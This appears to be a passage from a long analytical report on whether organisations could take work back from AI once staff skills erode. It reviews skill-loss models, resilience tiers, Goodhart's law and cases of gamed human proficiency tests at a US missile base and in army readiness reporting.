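*ρ* can also mislead because the formula uses each task's average time without specifying whether that is a person's time or the AI's. If AI takes over tasks that account for 20 of the 24 minutes and the organisation keeps the old times, *ρ* is 0.83 and the warning appears. If someone later enters the AI's times and it needs only a few seconds, the automated work may be recorded as 0 minutes, because the form accepts only whole numbers. *ρ* then drops to zero even though the process has not changed. An organisation that tracks *ρ* should keep using the times people needed before automation.

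### When a fallback counts

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), published in the same month, deals better with the manual backup. Shelby starts from a service that a firm must keep running and asks what would happen if the firm lost the AI. His AI Resilience Framework rates each AI dependency by how critical it is to the service and how easily the firm could do without it. A dependency is *substitutable* if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the firm could fall back on people or simpler software within its limit on disruption, and *irreducible* if neither is possible. Critical dependencies that are irreducible go into Tier 1, the most dangerous of four tiers. Critical ones with a substitute or fallback go into Tier 2, where the firm must rehearse going back.

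A written fallback is not enough to keep a dependency out of Tier 1. For Shelby, human oversight is a safeguard only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has shut down the manual process or let it decay, he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, even if the fallback is documented. The motivated assessor therefore could not use the old procedure in the shared folder to avoid Tier 1.

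One of Shelby's examples is a customer-service assistant backed by a call centre with enough staff to take over. He places it in Tier 2 and warns that the main danger is the temptation to cut staff until the call centre can no longer cope. Those cuts would move the assistant towards Tier 1 without any change to the AI. Commonwealth Bank came close to this in 2025.

The framework also covers AI that keeps running while its answers get worse. Shelby recommends setting a limit on errors as well as on downtime, so that a firm decides in advance how bad the results must be before it switches to the fallback. A limit on errors would also have helped AccComp after it returned to manual work.

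Shelby's tiers are still a coarse measure. He acknowledges that the framework has no numerical score for how easily a firm could replace an AI, and a manager could decide that one drill every five years is "often enough". Tier 2 also combines two kinds of reversion, to human staff and to another AI. The claims office's ten clerks are too few to be an adequate fallback, but the office would still count as substitutable if a rival AI supplier could take over its files. It would then be in the same tier as an insurer that had kept all its clerks. The Pentagon's switch from Claude to other models shows why the two kinds of reversion need separate ratings.

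Shelby adds up a firm's dependence on each AI supplier, because one supplier may support several services that seem unimportant on their own. An organisation should also add up how many departments rely on the same backup staff. If five departments each name the same ten clerks as their manual backup, each can truthfully record that it has a backup, but the clerks can't cover all five at once.

Shelby's rule could also repair the Santander form. In the formula for recovery, the backup entry is 0.7 if there is no manual backup and 0.3 if there is one. An organisation could replace it with

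backup entry = 0.7 − 0.4 × share of current volume that staff handled, to the required standard, in their latest test

A department that had never run a test would enter a share of zero. The claims office, with a share of under 7%, would get 0.67 instead of the 0.3 it could report today, and its entry would get worse if it dismissed more clerks or gave the AI more claims. The form would also need the date of the test, so the office could not rely on a good result from 2026 for the next ten years.

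## Which quantities predict whether people can return: models of skill loss

In several models from 2026, skill rises with practice and falls with reliance on AI, whereas the Santander projections use fixed yearly rates. The models then calculate when people would go back to working without AI. Nobody has tested these models on a real workforce, so their numbers are not forecasts. They are mainly useful for suggesting which quantities an organisation should measure, if their assumptions about skill are roughly right.

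### Copying more successful colleagues

Renaud Lambiotte of Oxford's Mathematical Institute published the most useful of these models in November, in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each person in the model works either alone or with AI, and has a skill between 0 and 1 that equals the value of the work they can do alone. Work done with AI has the same value, *b*, for everybody. If *b* is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of what a full expert produces alone.

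From time to time, each person looks at a random colleague. If that colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's value − own value)

People therefore tend to copy colleagues who do better, though they sometimes copy one who does worse. Between these decisions, their skill changes at a rate that depends on how they work:

- Working alone, skill rises at the rate *λ*ₕ × (1 − skill).
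- Working with AI, skill falls at the rate *λ*ₐ × skill.

In the base case, both rates are 0.2. If people reconsider about once a week, as in Lambiotte's illustration, someone who starts with no skill and works alone reaches 63% of full skill in five weeks.

People can copy a colleague's way of working but not the colleague's skill, so someone who decides to imitate an expert after relying on AI for a year has to start with whatever skill they have left.

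### Two thresholds

This creates hysteresis: the threshold for returning differs from the threshold for adopting AI. In the base case, a population of experts adopts AI only if *b* exceeds 1, because otherwise they do better alone. If skill never eroded, people would return as soon as *b* fell below 1. With erosion, a population that relies on AI returns only if *b* falls below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, experts keep working alone and AI users keep relying on AI, even though both have access to the same AI.

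Lambiotte finds the lower threshold by following one person who stops using AI while everyone else carries on. This person starts with almost no skill, improves with practice and may give up at any point. Working alone spreads if such people each convert more than one colleague, on average, before giving up, which requires their average skill during the attempt to exceed *b*. At the threshold, an attempt lasts two weeks on average, and the average skill during it is only 0.32. People would therefore keep using an AI worth 0.5, although any of them could do better after a month of working alone.

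Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, found the same pattern in a model of a single user. Once reliance on a tool has destroyed the user's competence, the tool's availability must fall far below the level at which competence collapsed before competence returns.

Both thresholds in Lambiotte's model concern people who are free to choose. If an organisation withdraws the AI, nobody can give up after two weeks, and everyone relearns. The model's equation for practice then gives the time needed to get from skill *s*₀ to a required skill *s*₁:

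time = ln[(1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁)] / *λ*ₕ

At the base rate, staff with no skill left would reach 90% of full skill in about 11.5 weeks, and staff who had kept half their skill would take about eight. The 0.32 threshold is therefore a poor guide to planned reversion, where remaining skill and the speed of relearning matter more. *The Capability Transfer* also says a firm can calculate rebuilding time from its staff's assessed skill, but that management accounts leave it out. In that paper's model, wage savings rise whether or not the firm still has a pipeline of trained people, so they are not evidence that the pipeline still exists.

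### Speed of relearning and speed of forgetting

In Lambiotte's model, doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people stop using the AI while it is still fairly good. Changing the speed of forgetting moves neither threshold, because experts have not forgotten anything yet and a lone person who stops using AI has already forgotten nearly everything.

Forgetting matters for how easily a population tips into dependence. With *b* at 0.6, and once people's skills have adjusted to how they work, the tipping points are as follows:

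| Speed of forgetting, *λ*ₐ | Share of AI users beyond which everyone ends up using AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 48% |

An organisation therefore needs to know both speeds, and the speed of relearning is harder to find. The colonoscopy and pilot studies looked for lost skill but didn't time how long anyone took to regain it. AccComp's accountants relearned their work, but nobody recorded their progress. An insurer that counts how many attempts newcomers need to reach its standard already has a rough measure of relearning speed, though people usually relearn a job faster than newcomers learn it.

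### Who holds the skill

Suppose an organisation has 100 people, of whom 70 use AI and 30 work alone. Sixty of them are experts with a skill of 1 and the rest have no skill, so the average is 0.6. Lambiotte's simulations of populations with these proportions follow a simple rule when *b* is 0.6. People return to working alone if

share of experts among those working alone > 1.13 − 0.80 × share of experts among AI users

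The same sixty experts can then produce opposite results:

| Experts working alone | Experts using AI | Share needed among those working alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 70 | 79% | Everyone works alone |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 45 of 70 | 62% | Everyone uses AI |
| 0 of 30 (0%) | 60 of 70 | 44% | Everyone uses AI |

An expert who works alone counts for about as much as three experts who use AI, because the AI users keep losing skill until they return. The ratio here is 2.9, but it would be about 2.5 if people forgot half as fast and about 5 if they forgot twice as fast.

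Lambiotte also compared how well different summaries of the starting position predict the result of each simulation. The figures are percentages of runs predicted correctly:

| Prediction based on | *b* = 0.6, 60% use AI | *b* = 0.6, 70% use AI | *b* = 0.6, 80% use AI | *b* = 0.75, 42% use AI | *b* = 0.75, 57% use AI, skill adapts faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common result | 55.0 | 71.4 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
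| Average skill of everyone | 80.8 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 86.7 |
| Average skill of each group | 85.1 | 87.8 | 96.4 | 94.1 | 84.3 |
| Both averages and the spread of skill among those working alone | 96.7 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| Results of other runs from the same start | 96.2 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 93.4 |

Predictions based on average skill are up to 16 percentage points less accurate than those based on the fullest description. Their 96.6% accuracy in the middle column is only 2.2 points better than guessing the same result every time, which would be right in 94.4% of runs.

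On its own, splitting the average by group barely helps, and in the last column it makes the prediction worse. The equations behind that row leave out differences between people within a group. In the simulations, the least skilled of those working alone switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of those still working alone. Because the equations leave this out, they predict dependence too often.

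The average score of staff who work without AI could mislead an organisation that tracks nothing else. The average may rise for several years because the weakest people keep leaving the group, even as the number who can do the work falls. The organisation should keep individual scores and count how many people in each group meet the standard.

### Four months of cheap AI

A temporary price cut can have a permanent effect in this model. To show this, Lambiotte has people choose at random in 2% of their decisions, so a few always try the other way of working. This narrows the range in which both states are stable to 0.48–0.82.

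Nearly everyone starts out working alone. A temporary price cut then raises the AI's net benefit, *b*, from 0.6 to 1.2. If people reconsider weekly and the cut lasts 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations go back to working alone once it ends. If it lasts 16 weeks, 30% of the populations stay with AI, and if it lasts 17 weeks or more, all of them do. By then people have lost so much skill that AI is better than working alone even at the old price.

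The critical period depends on how fast people forget. It is 37 weeks if they forget at a quarter of the base speed and 11 weeks at four times the base speed. It also rises to about 24 weeks if random choices are reduced to 0.5% of decisions, because AI use then takes longer to spread.

Employees rarely pay for the AI they use at work, so a discount would normally affect them through their employer's decisions. But an employer on an introductory price might plan to reconsider using the AI when the discount ends, then find that its staff can no longer do the work without it. Testing staff shortly before the discount starts and again midway through would give the employer some warning.

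### More varied AI output

The benefit of AI can also fall as more people use it, because their work becomes alike. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a closely related model. When AI-assisted work looks similar, people who work without AI stand out, which gives others a reason to work without it too.

If AI output becomes more varied, its sameness gives people less reason to return to working without AI. In one comparison, the threshold for returning fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the threshold for adopting AI hardly moved, from 0.96 to 0.95. More original output would therefore attract few new users but make existing users much less likely to leave. This matters for work such as advertising or fiction, but sameness would not push an insurer's staff away from AI, because an insurer wants to treat similar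 claims alike.

Frigerio and colleagues also derive a relation that researchers could check in a real workforce. If AI use and skill have settled, then

skill gap between the groups = variance of skill / [(1 − *η*) × *x* × (1 − *x*)]

where *x* is the share of people using AI and *η* is the lowest skill to which they fall. Suppose *η* is 0, 40% of staff use AI, and the variance of everyone's unaided scores is 0.12. Those who work alone should then score 0.5 higher on average than those who use AI. A firm that had measured *η* separately could check this with a single round of tests. A very different gap would mean that skill was still changing or that the model was wrong.

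### The "enrichment paradox"

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a bleaker conclusion. Their model, from March, follows a population's skill *H* and the share of its work *D* that it gives to AI. Skill changes at the rate

*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

In the model, skill changes through learning and forgetting. People learn only if they do some of the work themselves, and their speed depends on the skill they already have, so people with almost none learn very slowly. People hand over more work when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own and when their colleagues hand over more.

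In the simulations, better AI does limited damage to skill up to a point and then destroys most of it:

| AI ability, *K* | Human skill that remains |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The paper puts the threshold at about 0.85, where the fall is steepest. The paper is named after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

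Park and colleagues then tested a practice floor with *K* at 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, or about one day a week, raised their remaining skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more skill, but it is still less than a third of full skill. Only the highest floor they tried, 40%, kept skill above one half.

These numbers have a weak basis. For each field, Park and colleagues took one reported decline and calculated the forgetting rate that would produce it. In colonoscopy, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives −ln(1 − 0.21) / 12, or 0.02 a week. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have "zero degrees of freedom". They also report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per school session with a rate per month.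 The simulations use a baseline rate of 0.03 per time step, which matches none of these estimates.

Some of the declines don't measure lost skill either. The paper assumes that airline pilots had lost 38% of their skill because 38% of them failed certain tasks. But a failure rate doesn't measure how much skill was lost, even if every pilot would once have passed. If the pass mark is 70 and every pilot's score falls from 75 to 69, the failure rate is 100% although scores fell by only 8%. The education figure comes from the Turkish pupils, who had no established skill to forget.

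For its main test, the paper uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Its model, which explains changes in the scores by the spread of internet use, accounts for 94.6% of the variation. But nearly all of this period came before ChatGPT, and schools changed in many other ways. Each round of PISA also tests different pupils, so a lower score is not evidence that anyone lost a skill. Park and colleagues accept that these data can't establish the cause.

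The model's advantage over simpler curves may also come from how the paper counts parameters. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the model gets 521 with three parameters, and separate straight lines for each country get 541 with thirty. But the model must start each of the 15 countries from a different score, which three shared parameters can't do. If the paper took the starting scores from the data, counting them as parameters would raise the model's result to about 590, much worse than the straight lines.

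### Is the loss permanent?

The claim that matters most for reversibility is that recovery would be extremely slow. Park and colleagues write that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it, even with the AI gone. Elsewhere they give a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of *ε*. Solving their equation with their stated values (*α* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01 and *D* = 0) gives

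ln[(0.51 / 0.50) / 0.01] / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

The figure of 2,000 doesn't seem to account for learning speeding up as skill returns. With *β* at 0.03, complete reliance on AI takes about 100 units to reduce skill from 1 to 0.05. Relearning in this model therefore takes roughly as long as forgetting, which doesn't support the paper's warning that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation.

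For organisations that keep a little skill, the table gives the time the equation predicts they will need to reach half of full skill once the AI is gone, as a share of the time needed when starting from nothing.

| Skill left when the AI goes | Lambiotte's equation | Park and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 85% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 23% |

If learning depends on existing skill, as Park and colleagues assume, a small amount of practice could more than halve the retraining time. If it doesn't, the same practice saves much less. An organisation could test which assumption is closer to the truth by scoring trainees every week. Progress that is fastest at the start would fit Lambiotte's equation, while a slow start followed by faster progress would fit the equation of Park and colleagues.

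The threshold of 0.85 would be much less useful to track. The paper estimates *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on professional and knowledge tests by those of human experts, capped at 1. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. AI has improved greatly since then, so *K* must now be close to 1 and would barely change from year to year.

### When costs alone decide

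Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, consider a firm that always gives a task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, after adding a charge for risk. Their July paper proves that once AI is cheaper for a task, the work never returns to people, as long as four conditions hold:

- The cost of human work stays fixed.
- The organisation's constraints stay fixed.
- The cost of AI never rises.
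- Switching is free.

This result follows almost directly from the conditions, which hold fixed everything that could make people the cheaper choice. Banerjee and Singh write that irreversibility "is not absolute" and that better-trained staff, riskier AI, new regulation or switching costs could change the result. Claude's removal from the Pentagon and Italy's ChatGPT ban both began with a government order, which the second condition rules out.

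The result also describes what a firm would choose to do rather than what it could do. A widening cost gap is a reason to expect that managers will stop paying for clerks to keep practicing, but it doesn't measure whether the clerks can still do the job.

Switching costs cause hysteresis here too. Suppose a clerk settles a claim for €10 and the AI does it for €5. If switching were free, the work would return to clerks when the AI's cost passed €10. If hiring and retraining added €3 to each claim, the AI's cost would have to pass €13. This threshold would rise the longer the clerks went without practice.

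### From the models to a workforce

Lambiotte did not calibrate his model against data, and Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test. Surveys of AI users can't supply the missing evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that surveys link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking without establishing that anyone's skill declined. People with weaker skills may use AI more, as Lambiotte's model would predict even before any skill loss.

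A fair test would follow the same people's AI use and unaided performance for years, including at least one period when the AI became worse or more expensive. Lambiotte predicts that the skill of people who work alone, and of those who adopted AI recently, would then be a better indicator of who returns than adoption or average skill.

Lambiotte's basic model assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it, but an experienced lawyer may get much more out of an AI than a beginner. When he let skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of *b* in which both states are stable shrank from a width of 0.24 to as little as 0.05, so lock-in may be much rarer in jobs like the lawyer's.

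The model also assumes that staff choose how to work and that nobody leaves. At the claims office, managers made that choice and most of the clerks left. An organisation would therefore need to multiply skill by the number of people who have it and by how much work each can do, then compare the result with the work that would come back.

Scoring the two groups separately would also create a new way to cheat. If skill counts three times as much among people who work without AI, a manager can raise the total by moving the most skilled workers who use AI into that group shortly before the test. The organisation should assign people to groups by their logged AI use over the previous six months, plus any use it can detect outside its own systems.

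## When proficiency tests are gamed: US nuclear missile crews

Officers at an American nuclear missile base shared answers to their proficiency tests for about two years. The Air Force was testing them for an event that might never happen, so their everyday work would not show whether they were ready. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff could work without AI has much the same problem.

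### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. Its launch officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90% to pass, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Raatz writes in *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action* that the tests were meant to validate crews' knowledge of the nuclear mission. They covered codes, how to operate the missiles and how to respond to launch orders, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*.

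Officers wanted 100%, though, because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide whom to promote. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* reports that the Air Force took 17 launch officers at another base off duty after they received a poor grade in missile operations, even though the grade was a pass.

Senior officers said nobody had needed to cheat to pass. That may be true, because a perfect record is far harder to achieve than a pass. The table assumes that all questions are equally hard and that each officer knows a fixed share of the answers.

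| Share of the material an officer knows | Chance of passing one test | Chance of perfect scores on all three tests in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 1% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 16% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 40% |

An officer who knew 98% of the material would almost always pass but would answer every question correctly in only about one month in six. Among officers this good, differences in scores would come mostly from luck or cheating, so the scores were a poor basis for promotion.

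The Air Force discovered the cheating by accident when agents investigating illegal drugs searched officers' phones and found test material. The evidence eventually covered November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators nicknamed the four officers at the centre of the exchange "the librarians", according to PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014).

Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, at first reported that one officer had sent answers to 16 others and that 17 more had known about it. None of them had told their superiors. By March 2014 the Air Force had investigated 100 officers and cleared nine. The other 91, some of whom had only known about the cheating, were nearly half of the base's launch officers, who numbered roughly 190 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

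Nine officers in leadership posts lost their jobs and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force found that none of them had taken part in the cheating. But in its survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed at least partly that squadron leaders knew about improper behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

### Was career pressure to blame?

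The cheating at Malmstrom suggests, but doesn't prove, that a readiness test stops being informative once careers depend on every mark. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, blamed the demand for perfection, but also said the cheating would probably never have happened without a few individuals at its centre, most of whom were under investigation over drugs. The Air Force found no cheating at the other two missile bases, where crews were under the same pressure. However, it looked much less closely there, because it relied on questioning people, while at Malmstrom it had phones to search.

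Other evidence points to a wider problem. The Associated Press reports that instructors at the Air Force's training base in California led students to expect help on tests, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that many crew members at Malmstrom believed sharing answers was widespread. Officers probably cheated because of career pressure, and the four "librarians" made it easy.

High stakes alone don't necessarily ruin a test. A licence test also puts careers at risk, but mainly for people near the pass mark. At Malmstrom, even officers who could pass comfortably had a reason to cheat, because each lost mark could keep them from being promoted.

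The Air Force soon changed the scoring to pass or fail. Lowther reports in *A year later* (2015) that the Air Force then replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in a launch simulator, where mistakes carry no penalty. Wilson also planned to evaluate each officer over a 17-month cycle, partly by watching them at work. Lowther, who had been on the investigation team, saw dramatic change when he returned to the bases, but he gives no figures on whether crews had become more competent or more honest.

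Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show how large people's errors were, as in the test of long-haul captains. An organisation could avoid this by recording full scores for its trainers and telling managers only who passed.

### Training that existed only on certificates

The missile officers had to take a test, but many other measures of readiness rely only on a unit's own report. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a US Army War College study, Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers about how they coped with compulsory training. Officers often began by denying that they had ever filed a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually started to describe how they did it.

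The army had demanded more than anyone could do. Wong and Gerras cite a 2002 study that counted 297 days of compulsory training for company commanders to fit into 256 available days. Even if commanders used every available day, they could have completed only 86% of the training, but they could seldom report less than full compliance. One captain explained that a squad of nine would pick its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if he were told to move them.

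The people who received such reports often knew the reports were wrong. "Nobody believes the data", one officer on the army's headquarters staff said. Officers were therefore spending a lot of time on figures from which the army learned little.

One colonel said American units rated the foreign forces they worked with as less ready when the units arrived and more ready when the units were about to leave. The ratings would mislead anyone who tracked readiness over many years, because they would show steady progress under every unit, then a sudden fall whenever a new one took over.

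Wong and Gerras do not estimate what share of reports are false, and people who volunteer stories in a discussion may pick the most striking ones. But the overload Wong and Gerras describe is easy to check for. Before an organisation requires unaided practice, skill tests and reviews of manuals, it should add up the hours they take. If staff don't have that much time, some of the reports will be false.

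A similar gap appeared among guards at US nuclear sites in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that they spent about 40% less time on refresher training than the 2004 plan specified. It also found evidence that the contractor had reported planned hours as actual hours for some guards.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All of them can affect a measure of whether people could take work back from AI.

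*Regressional* effects come from chance. A score reflects ability plus luck, so choosing the people with the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a department averages 70 on an unaided test and luck accounts for half of the variance in scores. A manager who wants a good result next year tests only the best staff, who averaged 90 this year. Their expected ability is 70 + 0.5 × (90 − 70), or 80. The 90 therefore overstates even these people's ability, and the department's average is still 70. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest of the four effects to beat, because statistics can correct for the luck.

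*Extremal* effects appear when someone pushes a measure so far that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose the claims office's score is the share of a day's claims that its ten clerks can settle without AI. On a day with 3,000 claims, they score under 7%. If the manager instead chooses a day with only 150 claims, they score 100%. On days that quiet, the score no longer measures capacity. It would stay at 100% even if two clerks left, because the other eight can settle 160 claims.

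*Causal* effects occur when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect. A department with a detailed manual has usually employed people who knew the work well enough to write it. If a manager keeps an AI-written manual for the auditor, having it does not give the department that knowledge.

*Adversarial* effects come from people whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. If a bonus depends on the yearly reversal drill, staff have a reason to rehearse that drill. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, describes a similar case in 2003 at Y-12, the plant that made Fogbank, during a test meant to provide realistic data for the plant's security plan. Guards repelled four mock attacks, but at least two guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks the day before. The Southeast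 Missourian's *Guards at nuclear weapons plant were warned of terror exercise* reports that each mock attack cost up to $85,000 and that the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable".

These effects often occur together, and a manager who deliberately picks a quiet day is also acting adversarially. Telling them apart still helps because they need different remedies. Running the test at full volume deals with the quiet day, and giving the manual to a newcomer shows whether the manual works. Neither would stop staff from rehearsing a drill they had seen in advance.

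Chasing a score can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. Leaked answers can create gaps that large, since someone who knows half the material can score 100%. If weaker staff are more likely to use the answers, an organisation that picks its emergency team by test score could get a worse team than if it had picked at random.

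### Does surprise help?

The usual remedy for rehearsed drills and well-chosen days is to inspect without notice. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested this in a randomised trial at 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Every hospital was given a date for a meeting with inspectors and had reason to expect the inspection in the two days before it. Inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each hospital on 113 indicators covering organisation, patient care and patient safety.

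Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings when the visit was a surprise and 96.5% when it was announced. After adjustment, the rate across 16,202 ratings was 0.6 percentage points lower for surprise visits, with a margin of error from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The trial therefore found no evidence that surprise visits uncover more problems. Ehlers and colleagues had expected a difference of 5 points, but their result makes a difference that large very unlikely.

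A smaller difference could still matter. Inspectors found shortcomings in only 3.5% of ratings at the hospitals that knew the inspection date, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points would mean about 70% more shortcomings.

The trial is also weak evidence about tests on which people's careers depend. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot study with a contrary result, in which more organisations were likely to fail at short notice than in their previous inspection. But that study relied on a comparison with an earlier inspection, which is less reliable than random assignment.

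Skill tests may also be easier to prepare for than hospital inspections. A claims manager with a week's notice can put the best clerks on duty and have them practise, whereas a hospital has to bring many departments up to standard. Surprise probably helps most when the stakes are high and preparation is easy. A trial could check this by varying the notice and the stakes.

Unannounced tests would have done little to prevent cheating at Malmstrom, because officers could have kept the answers on their phones until the test came. Staff also know when a surprise test has begun, and they may take more care than usual while someone is watching. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* describes surprise inspections of American hospitals as high-pressure periods. Withdrawing AI from a whole office without warning would also make customers wait, but an organisation could limit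 the disruption by testing a few people at a time and leaving the AI on for everyone else.

### Random selection and outside testers

Random selection prevents a manager from choosing the best staff or the easiest cases. It can also replace some of the signatures the army relied on, and Wong and Gerras recommend sampling or auditing for minor requirements. Suppose a department certifies that all 200 of its staff can do their work without AI, but 40 of them can't. An auditor who tests ten people at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 40. The auditor needs to watch them work without AI, because even those who can't may have certificates.

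Testing people at random doesn't help if the questions leak. After a security breach at Y-12 in 2012, inspectors planned to quiz a random sample of a few dozen guards. One inspector then found a copy of the test and answers in a guards' patrol vehicle, Oak Ridge Today reports. The inspectors came from an Energy Department office outside the plant, according to *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012). Outside testers should keep the questions to themselves until the test begins.

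An organisation can also use test scores to detect leaked answers. It could give staff 25 cases from earlier years and 25 new ones of similar difficulty. If scores on the old cases keep rising while scores on the new ones stay the same, staff have probably seen or remembered the answers.

For facts that staff must know by heart, it is simpler to give everyone the questions in advance, so that there are no secret questions to leak. Air Force flying crews usually receive a master file of the questions they will be tested on, and Wilson thought missile crews could too. This would work for testing whether staff know the steps for shutting down a faulty AI system, but not whether they have the judgement to spot a fraudulent claim, because they could memorise the answer without learning how to reach it.

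Outside testers have less reason than a department's own managers to want a high score, but they can miss problems. A 2013 review rated America's nuclear force "thoroughly professional", according to PBS, at a time when officers at Malmstrom were already sharing test answers.

### Keeping scores apart from rewards

Removing the reward is the only one of these defences that weakens the motive to cheat. If a clerk's promotion doesn't depend on an unaided test, she can admit what she doesn't know and somebody can teach her. Wilson said that fear of failure had kept missile crews from identifying and working on their weaknesses.

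But people may not try hard when nothing depends on the result, so a low score could reflect boredom rather than lost skill. Recording how long they spend on each case would help tell the two apart.

Protecting the clerks is not enough if their manager has promised savings from AI and needs a good reversibility score to keep those savings. An organisation could judge managers on whether the tests took place as planned and send the results to someone with no stake in the automation budget.

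A poor result still has to lead to some action, or the test is pointless. If it brings extra staff, an overstretched department has a reason to do badly, much as the American units had a reason to give low ratings when they arrived. Extra practice time is a safer response, because a department gains little by pretending to need it.

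## A test programme that could run for years

Random selection and outside testers help prevent manipulation of a single test. An organisation that wants to follow its staff's abilities for ten years must also decide what to measure and how small a decline it needs to detect. Gan and Gan propose a method for one common kind of work, finding errors in material that an automated checker normally also inspects. They ask whether staff could still find those errors if the checker stopped working, and for how long.

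### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose an insurer gives a clerk 200 settled claims, of which 100 contain a mistake. The clerk rejects 90 of the faulty claims and 5 of the correct ones, so her hit rate is 90% and her false-alarm rate is 5%. Both rates are needed, because a clerk who rejected every claim would have a hit rate of 100%.

The sensitivity index, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates:

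*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Since *z*(90%) is 1.282 and *z*(5%) is −1.645, the clerk's *d′* is about 2.93, compared with zero for someone who guesses.

The index measures how well the clerk can tell faulty claims from correct ones, regardless of how readily she rejects claims. If she became more cautious and her false-alarm rate fell to 1%, she would find only 73% of the errors, but her *d′* would still be 2.93. A manager who tracked only the hit rate would wrongly conclude that she had lost skill.

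Gan and Gan also use *d′* to separate what people contribute from what the checker contributes. In their model, the squared *d′* values of independent sources of evidence add up. Suppose staff alone find 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, which gives a *d′* of 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. The checker alone has a *d′* of 2.5, or 6.25 when squared. Together, their squared *d′* should be 8.96, which means finding 91% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. If staff who use the checker find only 80%, they are doing no better than the checker would by itself. They may be deferring to it, or both may be noticing the same errors.

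The checker needs a yearly test of its own on recent cases. Otherwise it could get worse as the work changes, without anyone declaring a failure.

### A better checker and a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each chooses how much practice and training to pay for, and tries to minimise its total cost, including the harm from missed errors.

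| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker finds nearly all the errors, so while it works, better-trained staff would catch few more, and the organisation stops paying for practice. When the checker fails, staff find only 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the specific training would find. The organisation then starts retraining staff, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

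Gan and Gan chose these parameters for illustration, and a "period" has no fixed length. Gan and Gan also assume that human skill and the checker can replace each other, so the result may not hold for a tool whose output only an expert can interpret.

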